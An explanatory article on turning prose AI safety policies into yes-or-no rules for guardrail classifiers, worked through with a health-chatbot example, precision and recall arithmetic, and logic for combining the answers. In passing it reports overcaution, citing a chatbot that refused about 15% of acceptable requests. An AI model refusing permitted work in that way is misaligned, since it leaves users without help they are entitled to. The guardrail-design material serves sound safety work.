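# Splitting AI safety policies into yes-or-no rules for guardrail classifiers

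## What a guardrail classifier decides, and why its policy is split into rules

A guardrail classifier is a model that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and decides whether they break a written policy. It is separate from the system it checks, and is typically much smaller than the model that responds to users. Companies add one because a language model's safety training doesn't prevent every bad output, and because many products have requirements that model developers didn't anticipate. For example, a bank may not want its assistant to recommend shares, and a pharmacy may not want its assistant to diagnose illnesses.

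Lawyers, clinicians or moderation staff usually write the policy in prose, for human readers. A developer can get a verdict (violated or not violated) with a single judgment, by giving a model the whole policy and asking once. Alternatively, the developer can split the policy into rules, each a yes-or-no question that someone can answer without seeing the rest of the policy. Each rule then gets its own check, which is a classifier call or a few lines of code, and a fixed formula, called the combination logic, turns the answers into a verdict. It isn't obvious that splitting is worth the extra work.

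### Where the classifier sits and what it returns

In *GSPR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the classifier's job as a function, (y, c) = G(S, x). S is the policy, given as a set of categories, and x is the text under review, which is either a user's prompt alone or a prompt with the model's response. The output y is "safe" or "unsafe", and c names the category the text violates, if any.

An input guard reads the prompt before the main model does. It can stop an attempted jailbreak early and avoid running the main model on a request that the product would refuse anyway. An output guard reads the response before the user does and catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that a developer can often hide the delay from an input check by running it alongside the main model, while an output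 check may force the product to hold back text that it would otherwise stream to the user. In the set-up that Li and colleagues describe, an unsafe prompt gets an automatic refusal, while the main model writes a new response to replace an unsafe one.

Agents are language models that can send emails, edit files or call other software, so their actions need a guard as well as their words. A classifier can check each tool call before it runs and decide whether to allow it. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of classifier in *Jev-Guard*. It cut the mean review time per task to 1.33 seconds, from 4.80 seconds with a fine-tuned language model as judge, and they observed no policy violations under either guard. A classifier can also read the whole record of what an agent did. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that the decision then depends heavily on how the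 rule is worded. If a tool call fails, the agent has broken a ban on attempting the operation but not a ban on completing it. A malicious instruction in the record also does not prove that the agent obeyed it.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes outputs ranging from a single 0 or 1, to a label for the category or rule that the text breaks, to a verdict with a list of rule identifiers and a sentence or two of reasons. Longer outputs are easier to audit but take longer to produce. Speed matters because guardrails often sit on the critical path, as *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) says of image guardrails, so nobody sees the content until the classifier has finished.

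### Fixed categories and supplied policies

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for classifiers built on a language model. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three quarters of them and kept the rest for evaluation. Their labels covered six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories. None of the six is medical advice, so a reply that tells a diabetic to skip insulin for a week doesn't fit comfortably into any of them.

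Llama Guard's categories are fixed more in its training than in its interface, which takes them as text in the prompt. Inan and colleagues dropped and renumbered categories during training so that the model would judge only by those listed in the prompt. They reported some success using new categories without further training. Later models differ in how far they allow new categories. In its comparison of guard models, *OwlSight* (2026) gave gpt-oss-safeguard a custom criterion as its policy but ran Qwen3Guard on only its built-in categories.

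The other kind of classifier reads whatever policy the developer supplies at run time. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, described a simple version in which the developer writes a policy document and gives it to a general language model along with the text to classify. They thought general models were too slow and too expensive for live moderation, and hoped for specialised ones. OpenAI released two in October 2025, which its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes as open-weight models trained to reason from a provided policy and label content under it. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model, which is useful because an ordinary action, such as sending a document, may be fine in one application and forbidden in another. But such models may not follow a long policy faithfully. Zhang, He and colleagues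 (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested fifteen models, and even the best found the exact set of broken rules in only 54.0% of the easiest cases.

Both kinds are in use in 2026, and some models are hard to classify. Artificial Analysis compared several guardrail models in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own models were among those tested. It ran Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard on their native categories, and gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma on a policy that the testers wrote. OpenAI, however, classes ShieldGemma as "prebaked". Other systems are hybrids. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a model that outputs a risk category as its first token, gives an explanation only on request, and also accepts a custom policy in the prompt. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), each call can specify which unsafe categories to look for and how sensitive to be.

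Developers can also use both kinds of classifier. OpenAI first runs small, cheap classifiers to pick out content that might be relevant, then runs the model that reads the policy on that content. According to the same guide, a traditional classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples will probably do better on the task it was trained for. A team with a new policy and no labelled examples can't train one, and the chatbot in the next example is in this position.

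### One sentence, read two ways

Suppose that a company runs a chatbot that answers the public's questions about symptoms, medicines and test results. The chatbot is no substitute for a clinician and has no access to anyone's medical records. Its policy, invented here as a running example, is one sentence long: *Replies must not give unsafe medical advice.*

A user with a cold asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day. The chatbot replies only that most adults can, at the doses on the packet. One careful reader passes the reply because it is accurate general information that a pharmacist would give most customers. Another flags it because the chatbot told a stranger that a treatment is fine without asking about stomach ulcers, kidney disease or pregnancy, or suggesting that she talk to someone who could ask.

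A second user writes that for a week his chest has felt tight whenever he climbs stairs. The chatbot replies that this is often muscle strain or acid reflux and tends to settle, says it is not a doctor, and suggests seeing one if the tightness continues. A reader checking for disclaimers and referrals would find both, but one who knows that chest tightness on exertion is a classic sign of heart disease would see that the reply tells the man to wait before getting medical help.

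Careful readers could disagree about both replies, because "unsafe" could refer to a reply's content or to its missing precautions, and "advice" could include or exclude a general fact offered to a particular person. Real policies settle these points differently. A policy prompt printed in *CourtGuard* (2026) forbids declaring a treatment safe without stating uncertainty or recommending a professional, so the ibuprofen reply probably breaks it and the chest reply, with its disclaimer, probably does not. A stricter rule, written at DeepMind in 2022, forbids medical advice altogether and requires the chatbot to suggest a doctor instead, but allows general questions about medicine. Under that rule, whether the ibuprofen reply is acceptable depends on whether her question was general. The chest reply looks worse than it does under the *CourtGuard* policy, because it is still advice even with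 a disclaimer.

### What splitting is supposed to buy

The DeepMind rule comes from Sparrow, an early system whose developers split good behaviour into separately judged rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for this question-answering chatbot, each short enough for a rater to understand without other context. Raters took one rule at a time, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether they succeeded. A classifier trained on those records estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a given dialogue.

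The main argument for splitting is that narrower questions get more consistent answers. Glaese and colleagues tested this by having raters judge the same dialogues against the specific harm rules and against one general rule, which forbade any statement that could be considered harmful. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (similar to Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement on whether Sparrow had broken any specific rule was 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the general rule. But 0.53 is not high, and agreement stayed low on subtle rules such as the one against microaggressions, since a narrow question can still be vague.

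Classifiers seemed to benefit too. A classifier that judged dialogues rule by rule reached an AUC of 0.85, while one trained on the same dialogues to judge overall safety reached 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen compliant dialogue.) With half the training data, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.69. These figures call for some caution because the test set held only about 160 dialogues. Some of the gap may also come from a difference in design, since the rule-by-rule classifier answered a yes-or-no question in words and the other used a separate output layer. More recently, *SCOPE* (2026) found that splitting policies improved accuracy most when a weak model ran the checks.

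Splitting a policy into rules should also make faults easier to find, because a verdict can be traced to the yes-or-no answer that produced it. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of hostile conversations overall, but that figure did not show that training had failed to help with medical advice at all. Glaese and colleagues found this in the breakdown by rule, and suspected it was because Sparrow could find persuasive web pages to back up its medical answers.

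When a developer can trace an error to one rule, they can fix that rule alone. If the chatbot's classifier misses the chest reply, a developer with separate rules can rewrite the question about urgent symptoms and retest only that check. A developer with a single prompt has to change the whole prompt, which may affect other decisions. Willner and Chakrabarti, who had run moderation teams at OpenAI and Meta, advise using small categories because coarse ones make it hard to isolate what confused the model. They base this advice on experience and give no measurements.

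### What splitting may cost

A rule judged alone can miss the context that decides the case. For example, the answer to "Does the reply tell the user to exceed the dose on the packet?" could be yes, yet the reply could be acceptable because the user's own doctor prescribed the higher dose and the chatbot was explaining the label. Zhang and colleagues build their harder test cases from this problem. Some of their policies contain exceptions that excuse a reply that breaks a rule, and others contain conditions that make an otherwise acceptable reply a violation. Anyone splitting such a policy has to restore the exceptions in the logic that combines the answers, and can get that wrong.

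More rules can also mean more classifier calls. Artificial Analysis calls a guardrail "a tax on every request", and twelve separate checks could multiply that tax by up to twelve. Sparrow's classifier avoided this by processing each dialogue once and reusing that computation for every rule, so total computation grew only slightly with the number of rules.

Coverage gaps, which are violations of the policy's intent that no written rule detects, are harder to engineer away. When raters tried to make Sparrow break its general harm rule, at least 19 of 566 dialogues, about 3%, contained harms that no specific rule covered. Because the raters were trying to elicit harm, that figure is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary traffic. But Glaese and colleagues had consulted the literature on harmful language before writing their rules and still left gaps. They suggest keeping a general rule as a catch-all,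 which brings back some of the vagueness that splitting was meant to remove.

Splitting a policy into rules leaves whoever writes the rules to decide what "unsafe" means. The agreement figures do not measure whether the rules are well chosen, because two raters can agree perfectly on a badly chosen question. *SCOPE* uses a language model to help split the policy and a stronger model as the standard of correctness, so the result is only as good as the stronger model's reading of the policy.

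### Counting errors

Testing these claims requires gold labels, the answers that testers treat as correct. Trained human labellers usually decide these answers. Comparing a classifier's verdicts with the gold labels gives a table of four counts. The counts here are invented and cover 10,000 of the chatbot's replies.

| | Violates the policy | Complies with the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
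| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of true violations that the classifier flags: 180 of 200, or 90%.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of compliant replies that it flags: 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Some sources report specificity instead, which is one minus this figure.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged replies that are true violations: 180 of 670, or about 27%.
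- **Base rate** is the share of all replies that are true violations: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.

If 2% of replies violate the policy, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate will be wrong in nearly three out of four of its flags. Precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of replies that violate the policy. When b is small, most flags fall on compliant replies even at a low f, because there are so many more of them.

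Test sets can therefore make a classifier look more precise than it would be in use. The sets that Artificial Analysis used include ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts of which roughly 7% are toxic, and XSTest, a set written by hand to provoke false alarms, of which 44% are unsafe. If the classifier in the table had the same recall and false-alarm rate on both, its precision would be about 58% on ToxicChat and 94% on XSTest.

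A classifier can also have high precision and still be useless. Feng and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, a test of custom policies, and measured 100% precision (every flag was correct) and 2.25% recall (the model missed nearly all violations). Zhang and colleagues note that DynaBench includes rules such as a ban on emojis, so a model trained on categories of harm was unlikely to flag such violations.

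For clinical tools, Artificial Analysis recommends prioritizing recall and accepting more false alarms, since a single miss can be unacceptable. The health chatbot arguably belongs in that group. But at the rates in the table, its guardrail would already block 2.7 acceptable replies for every bad one it caught, and users who can't get an answer about ibuprofen will look for one elsewhere.

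## Writing yes-or-no rules from a broad standard

The policy *Replies must not give unsafe medical advice* doesn't define "unsafe", so someone at the company has to decide what it means and write it down. A workable order is to list the clauses (the parts of the policy where breaking any one is a violation), define their terms, separate each clause's conditions from its exceptions, write one question per condition, and try the questions on borderline cases. Usually at least one of these cases exposes a bad definition, which the writer then has to change.

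### Listing the clauses

Suppose that the company's clinicians and lawyers agree on three clauses:

- The chatbot must not give a dose of a prescription medicine for a particular person, unless the operator (the company that runs the chatbot) has confirmed that the user is a clinician.
- The chatbot must not advise stopping a prescribed medicine without telling the user to consult the prescriber.
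- When a user describes emergency symptoms, the chatbot must direct them to emergency services.

These three clauses are much narrower than the sentence they replace. A reply that recommends herbal tea to an inhaler user instead of a check-up breaks none of them, though most readers would call it unsafe. The company can add a fourth clause to cover such replies or accept the gap.

A company that starts from a law or an industry standard has far more text, but a classifier can't use most of it. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns policy documents into rules. A language model extracts the rules from each passage, a later step merges duplicates, and a model then judges whether each remaining rule has an objective pass-or-fail test. Human annotators separately marked the passages that contained rules so the researchers could see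 how many of them the pipeline found.

| Document | Distinct rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs | Human-marked passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 | 55% |
| AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency | 117 | 43.6% | 7 | 71% |
| HIPAA, the US privacy rule for health records | 77 | 85.7% | 31 | 76% |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 | 75% |

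A guardrail classifier sees only inputs and outputs, so it could enforce at most 31 of the 77 HIPAA rules and none of those from the AI Act. The AI Act articles mostly require providers to do things like document their data and keep records, and nobody can tell from a chat whether they did. More of the HIPAA rules are enforceable, probably because many of them concern disclosing a patient's information, which a reply can do.

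Datla and colleagues' pipeline missed 45% of the passages that annotators had marked in the AI Act, so their description of its rules as a close match for human work seems generous there. The evidence is thinner for rules drawn from a company's own documents. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that large models were good at extracting policies from design documents and that smaller ones could then enforce them, but it tested only two applications, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs each. In either case, a person still has to read the source document and look for clauses that the model left out.

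### Defining the terms

Two people labelling the same reply may disagree about terms that seem clear, such as "prescription medicine", "stopping" and "emergency". *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) introduced CLUE, a method for checking images against safety rules that rewrites subjective rules before judging any images. The paper gives the prompt used to find them, which asks a language model to explain how objective a rule is and then score it from 1 to 10. Of the fourteen original rules, a ban on visible adult genitalia scored 10. A ban on showing people in swimwear or underwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way" scored lowest, at 6. To generate test images for that rule, the researchers asked for legs more than 90 degrees apart, which a labeller can check.

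The angle is easier to agree on, but using it changes which images are forbidden. The new rule would forbid an image of a swimmer doing the splits beside a pool but allow a suggestive pose at 80 degrees. A high score doesn't make a rule sensible. The ban on showing a person taking a shower or bath also scored 10, even though it would exclude many soap adverts.

It can help to describe content before deciding whether to forbid it. *ICM-Assistant* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) did this for the term "sexy" in image moderation by splitting it into how bare the body is, what the person is doing and where the camera is focused. Moderators then labelled combinations of these as allowed or not. One of the paper's two standards for children under 13 restricts clothing, while the other allows any clothing but forbids certain body positions. Wu and colleagues could switch between standards by changing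 the labels, without describing the images again.

Optional wording causes a different kind of vagueness, because no reply could break a clause saying that the chatbot "may suggest a pharmacist where helpful". In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in AI companies' own safety commitments, such as one company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input". They recommend if-then wording, which states when a duty applies. The chatbot's third clause already has this form.

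Definitions also need to cover details that the writer takes for granted. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a case in which people ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which didn't help users in other countries. The health chatbot's rule about emergency services could fail in the same way unless its definition excludes numbers that don't work where the user is.

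### Separating conditions from exceptions

CLUE next breaks each rule into preconditions, facts that must all be true for an image to violate it. For a ban on depicting people or animals who appear to have died violently, the preconditions are that a person or animal is visible, that a dead body is visible, and that the death appears to have been violent. A language model writes the preconditions, using two worked examples as a guide. Removing this step lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 82.7% with one vision model and from 86.2% to 82.2% with another. The whole method is slow, taking 22 seconds per image even with the fastest model the researchers timed. They suggest using CLUE to label training data for a smaller model, which would then make each judgment in one step.

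An exception excuses a reply that meets every condition. In the chatbot's first clause, the conditions are that the reply gives a dose of a prescription medicine and that the dose is for a particular person. There is an exception if the operator has confirmed that the user is a clinician. This exception needs its own question, partly because the evidence for it is in the account record, not the conversation.

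Exceptions are easy to lose when someone cuts a document into pieces. Datla and colleagues gave their model one sentence at a time and got incomplete rules whenever a clause depended on qualifiers in surrounding sentences. Giving it whole paragraphs worked best. Their format also has separate fields for conditions and exceptions, so that a reviewer who sees an empty field will check the original again.

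Even so, conditions were harder to extract than clauses. In one test, GPT-5-mini found 93% of the relevant passages, but its conditions scored only 0.44 for similarity to the human annotators' conditions, where 1 is a match. Its exceptions scored 0.91, though that score may be inflated, since many rules have no exceptions and two empty fields presumably count as a match.

A rule with a missing exception still returns an answer, so the mistake can go unnoticed. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a language model translated English rules into code, and three of the four translations that passed review contained silent errors in meaning. The sample is tiny, but the result is a good reason to compare each rule with the clause it came from.

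### Seven rules for the health chatbot

The three clauses become seven rules. Rules A, B and C test the first clause, D and E the second, and F and G the third.

| Rule | Question | Definitions that go with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the reply state a dose of a prescription medicine? | A dose is an amount, a frequency or a maximum, in figures or words. The rule includes a list of prescription medicines. |
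| B | Is the dose for a particular person? | Yes if the reply applies it to the user or to someone the user describes. No if the reply gives only a usual range. Not applicable if the reply states no such dose. |
| C | Has the operator confirmed that the user is a clinician? | Yes only if the account record shows it. The user's own claim does not count. |
| D | Does the reply advise stopping a prescribed medicine? | Stopping includes pausing and skipping doses. Agreeing with a user's plan to stop counts as advice. |
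| E | Does the reply say to consult the prescriber? | The prescriber is whoever prescribed the medicine or now manages the treatment. The reply must say to do this before any change. |
| F | Does the user describe emergency symptoms? | The rule includes a list of symptoms, which clinicians wrote. |
| G | Does the reply direct the user to emergency services? | This means calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department now. A phone number that doesn't work where the user is does not count. |

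A good rule tests one thing, relies on evidence available to the check, defines its terms and has a fixed set of answers. Rule C shows why the evidence must be available. A user can type "I'm a nurse" in any conversation, and a classifier reading only the conversation would have to guess whether to believe it, but a few lines of code can look up the account record. "Did the user come to harm?" would be a worse question than any of the seven, even if the company cares about the answer, because the answer isn't in the conversation or the account.

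The requirement to ask one thing is easy to break by accident. An early draft might have combined D and E: *Does the reply advise stopping a prescribed medicine and say to consult the prescriber?* Survey designers call this a double-barrelled question. Here is how it handles four replies to a user who is taking blood-pressure tablets:

| Reply | D | E | Combined draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how the tablets work | No | No | No |
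| Advises stopping the tablets and leaves out the prescriber | Yes | No | No |
| Advises stopping the tablets, but only after consulting the prescriber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advises staying on the tablets and consulting the prescriber before any change | No | Yes | No |

Only the second reply breaks the clause, but the draft gives the same answer for it as for the two harmless replies. Changing "and say" to "without saying" would single out the second reply, but errors would still be hard to trace. Splitting the draft into two questions solves both problems, and labellers who disagree can see which question they answered differently.

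### How well a model answers narrow questions

Mu and colleagues used this approach on a larger scale. Their questions look much like rules A to G, but they wrote them for training a chatbot rather than filtering its replies. They wrote 21 "propositions", which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user's request. A language model called the grader reads the conversation, along with instructions and a few worked examples, and answers only "yes" or "no". The researchers combined the probabilities that the grader assigned to each answer in a weighted sum, then added that sum to the reward that the chatbot received in training.

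The propositions describe a reply but don't rate it. For example, replies to people who mentioned self-harm had to encourage them to seek professional help, but the same encouragement was undesirable in a plain refusal to help with a crime. Mu and colleagues handled that difference when they combined the answers, so they could use the same question in both cases. Rule E works the same way for the chatbot. It records whether the reply mentions the prescriber, and the combination logic determines whether that matters.

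The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The grader's average accuracy across the propositions rose with model size, from 43.8% for the smallest model to 68.1% and 74.8% for the next two and 93.6% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. The grader might do worse on new replies, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same replies they had used for tuning.

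The smallest grader did worse than random guessing, perhaps because it answered "yes" too often. On whether a reply contained disallowed content, it scored 7.4%, while the next size up scored 92.5%. These figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if the smallest grader answered "yes" to nearly everything and the next one answered "no". So a grader that scores above 90% on a rare feature may never detect it.

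The largest grader's accuracy ranged from 99.6% on threatening language to 82.9% on whether the reply was "complete and accurate". That last proposition combines two questions, and judging whether a reply is accurate takes knowledge that isn't in the conversation. This may explain the low score, but one example isn't enough to show that simpler propositions are graded more accurately. The same grader scored only 90.9% on spotting a short apology, which seems simple.

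Mu and colleagues also report F1 scores for the finished chatbots, as distinct from the grader. The chatbot trained this way scored 97.1, against 91.7 for one trained on human feedback and 95.8 for one trained without safety data. F1 here combines the share of replies without unsafe content and the share of acceptable requests that the chatbot didn't refuse. In the human evaluation, the chatbot trained on human feedback gave no unsafe replies but refused about 15% of acceptable requests. The one trained with rules gave unsafe replies 2.7% of the time and refused 3.0% of acceptable requests. The rules produced a better balance by F1, but a company that cared mostly about unsafe replies might still prefer the chatbot trained on human feedback.

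### When a rule does not apply

Most rules in a long list are irrelevant to any given conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge replies against 100 safety rules. At first the model could only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a reply followed a rule. When the rule was about animal protection and the conversation was about cybercrime, the probabilities of the two answers fluctuated. Neither answer was right, so small differences in the text could change which one the model chose.

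Li and colleagues added a third answer, "Irrelevant", and scored each reply by the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If a rule doesn't apply, most of the probability goes to "Irrelevant", so the score stays near zero. They say this made the ratings more robust, but give no figures for the improvement.

The third answer doesn't fix a vague rule. GPT-4 wrote the 100 rules, and many are very broad, such as accepting the response that "creates the most positive impact". In one of the paper's examples, two replies list topics for a short video about pets. Neither discusses privacy, yet their scores for supporting "privacy-preserving practices" differ by 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1.

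The wording of a question affects how often it needs a third answer, "not applicable". When the user is asking about hay fever, "Does the reply follow the rule about emergency services?" has no good yes-or-no answer. Rule G is worded "Does the reply direct the user to emergency services?", so the answer is no, which is a fault only if the answer to F is yes. Of the seven rules, only B needs "not applicable", because it is about a dose and the reply may not give one. Without the third answer, some labellers would mark B "no" for a reply with no dose and others would leave it blank, so they would seem to disagree about the reply.

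Labellers should not use "not applicable" for hard cases. If a labeller can see a dose but can't tell whom it is for, the developer needs to know that the labeller is unsure, because B's definition may be unclear.

Another way to deal with irrelevant rules is to remove them before asking about any of them. CLUE compares each image with the text of each rule and skips the rules that seem unrelated. The best model tested for this step removed 73.7% of the rules, and recall of the rules that images had broken fell by only 1.7%.

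### Trying the rules on borderline cases

The most useful test cases are pairs that differ only in the one detail that determines whether the rule is broken. For each rule, CLUE's test set has unsafe images and safe images that come close to breaking it. For the ban on showing someone taking a shower or bath, the safe images include a full bathtub with nobody in it and a clothed person at a bathroom mirror with a towel over their shoulder. A classifier that has learned to flag bathrooms will wrongly flag these safe images.

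For rule B, a suitable pair would be a reply that gives the usual adult dose of a blood-pressure medicine and one that gives the same dose and adds "so that's what you should take". For rule D, the pair might be a reply that tells a diabetic to skip insulin for a week and one that explains what happens to people who skip it. Telling the diabetic to skip insulin counts as advice to stop only because D's definition includes skipping doses, which a writer might not think to include until a case like this came up.

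The ibuprofen reply from earlier now clearly passes. Ibuprofen and paracetamol at packet doses aren't prescription medicines, so the answer to A is no and B is not applicable. Nothing in the reply falls under the other two clauses. The reader who wanted more precautions may still think the reply was unsafe. If the company's clinicians agree, they should write a new clause instead of stretching A to cover the case, which would make A a worse question about prescription doses.

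The chest reply is harder. Suppose the first version of F's list includes "severe chest pain". The man wrote that his chest felt tight when he climbed stairs, so the answer to F is no, and a reply that told him to wait passes all three clauses. If the clinicians added "new chest tightness on exertion" to the list, the answer to F would be yes and the answer to G no, so the reply would break the third clause. But only an ambulance or an emergency department satisfies G, and for some of these users a same-day appointment might be enough. The company has to choose between sending some people to hospital unnecessarily and adding another rule for urgent cases that aren't emergencies. The running example keeps the seven rules and the longer list.

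Mu and colleagues refined their propositions in a similar way. They tested a proposition on all the labelled replies, read the mistakes, reworded it and tested it again, often several times. They could apply a corrected proposition to all the data at once, whereas changing the instructions for human labellers could mean discarding the labellers' earlier work. The labels need checking too. In the Wolfram Language paper, one set of rules turned out to be correct and the tests of it wrong.

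### Rules that are easy to check

A team that keeps the rules with the best test scores may keep the wrong ones. In Mu and colleagues' test, the largest grader was 99.1% accurate at spotting disclaimers, one of its best results. That score would make "Does the reply say that the chatbot is not a doctor?" an attractive rule for the health chatbot, but the chest reply would pass it.

The same thing can happen when people check organisations. Homewood and colleagues show how a reviewer could split an AI company's objective into yes-or-no controls. In their invented example, the objective is to keep the safety case accurate after release. A safety case is the company's written argument that its model is safe enough. The controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. A reviewer can verify all of these from documents,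 but the company could meet every control and still let the safety case go out of date if nobody at the meetings noticed what had changed.

A clinician can catch such a rule before it is used by trying to write a dangerous reply that passes it. For the disclaimer rule, this takes a few seconds, because adding "I'm not a doctor" to any bad advice is enough. Writing a dangerous reply that passes both D and E is harder, because a reply that advises stopping a medicine has to send the user to the prescriber before any change. A clinician could still do it, for instance by putting the referral after three paragraphs of reasons to stop today, and the company would then have to decide whether E's definition should exclude that reply.

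## Combining the answers into one verdict

For the health chatbot, the combination logic follows directly from the three clauses:

`violation = (A and B and not C) or (D and not E) or (F and not G)`

The brackets stand for the dose clause, the stopping clause and the emergency clause. "And" requires everything it joins to be true, "or" requires at least one of the things it joins to be true, and "not" reverses an answer.

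Suppose a user writes that she is a nurse, takes 10 mg of amlodipine a day for high blood pressure, and has swollen ankles. The chatbot replies that swelling is a common side effect and that she should take 5 mg a day instead. The reply states a dose of a prescription medicine (A is yes) and applies it to her (B is yes), but her account record doesn't confirm that she is a clinician (C is no), so the dose bracket is true. The reply doesn't advise stopping the tablets (D is no), and swollen ankles aren't on the clinicians' list of emergency symptoms (F is no), so the other two brackets are false whatever the answers to E and G. One true bracket makes the reply a violation. If the operator had confirmed that she was a nurse, C would be yes and the same reply would comply.

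A developer who removes a "not" by rewording the question has a new rule to test. For instance, E could become "Does the reply fail to mention the prescriber?", but a model may not answer the two versions as opposites. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) treats this as framing bias, and tests for it by asking models both whether a response is toxic and whether it is non-toxic.

### How rules affect one another

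In *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts split the public moderation policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 atomic rules, the smallest conditions that someone can check for a post. They also labelled 92 relations of four types between the rules.

| Relation | Meaning | Example from the health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | One rule must hold before another applies | The reply has to mention emergency services (G) only if the user describes emergency symptoms (F) |
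| Override | One rule cancels the usual effect of another | Confirmation that the user is a clinician (C) lifts the ban on personal doses |
| Threshold | One rule moves the boundary at which another takes effect | None of the seven rules does this |
| Independent | Both rules matter, but neither affects the other | The ban on personal doses and the ban on advice to stop a medicine |

In a formula for violations, gating usually becomes "and", an override becomes "and not", and independent bans are joined with "or". A threshold is harder to express. Suppose the company decides that even a usual dose range is too risky to give for children. It adds a rule, H, for whether the patient is a child, and the dose bracket becomes (A and (B or H) and not C). Unless C applies, a reply about a child now breaks the clause if it states any dose, while a reply about an adult still breaks it only if it applies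 the dose to a particular person.

Two people can disagree about how D and E are related and still write the same formula, (D and not E). One might see E as an override, because sending the user to the prescriber lifts the ban on advice to stop. The other might see D as a gate, because advice to stop creates a duty to mention the prescriber.

Lu and colleagues tested whether ten vision-language models could recover the relations from a policy's text and its list of atomic rules. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each relation type and averages the results. The best model, Gemini 3.1, scored 64.8, while two human experts averaged 86.7 on a subset. Gemini 3.1 scored 88.6 on gating and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.9 on overrides, but no model scored above 53.5 on thresholds or 52.5 on independent rules. Six of the seven smaller models scored zero on independent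 rules, presumably because they reported links that weren't in the policy.

That last mistake would be serious in a guardrail. If a model treated the dose and stopping clauses as two halves of one condition, it would join them with "and", and the reply about amlodipine would pass because it didn't also advise stopping the tablets. Other mistakes would be harmless, such as calling E an override when the experts had called it a gate, so the scores probably overstate how often the resulting verdicts would be wrong.

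Training a model for moderation did not seem to help it combine rules. LLaVAGuard-7B, a safety model, scored highest of the ten models at spotting prohibited content (83.7) but scored zero on thresholds, overrides and independent rules. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, scored about 38 on both thresholds and overrides. A model that is good at applying individual rules may therefore be a poor choice for combining them.

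Models also struggled to apply exceptions consistently. Lu and colleagues took posts whose verdict depended on the audience or purpose, then supplied different versions of that missing context. The best model got every version of a post right only 35.4% of the time, against 84.2% for the experts. Rule C raises the same problem for the chatbot, since one fact about the user reverses the verdict on an identical reply. A written formula will apply that exception every time, provided a person has checked that the formula includes it.

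### Counting and weighting the answers

Many systems that ask a model yes-or-no questions count the answers. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) did this to judge the quality of summaries and chat replies. It worded every question so that "yes" was good and used the share of yes answers as the score, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. The paper compared this with G-Eval, an existing method that asks a model for a numerical rating. On summaries, agreement across twelve models rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with CheckEval, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Correlation with human ratings also improved for all twelve models on summaries and for ten of them on chat replies.

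Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Ask, Don't Judge*. A model writes narrow questions from a task description and answers each one independently, and the system combines the answers into scores for several qualities. They report that this matched or beat G-Eval and other strong methods on three benchmarks.

Counting the yes answers works for quality because a small fault should lower the score only a little. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a chat reply failed one of eight questions, which asked whether each sentence was relevant to the topic. The reply scored 0.88 for naturalness, and human raters had given it full marks.

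But a reply violates the policy if it breaks even one clause. If the health chatbot's policy had twenty clauses, the chest reply could comply with nineteen and score 0.95 despite breaking the emergency clause. Only a pass mark of 100% fixes this, and that is equivalent to the "or" in the formula.

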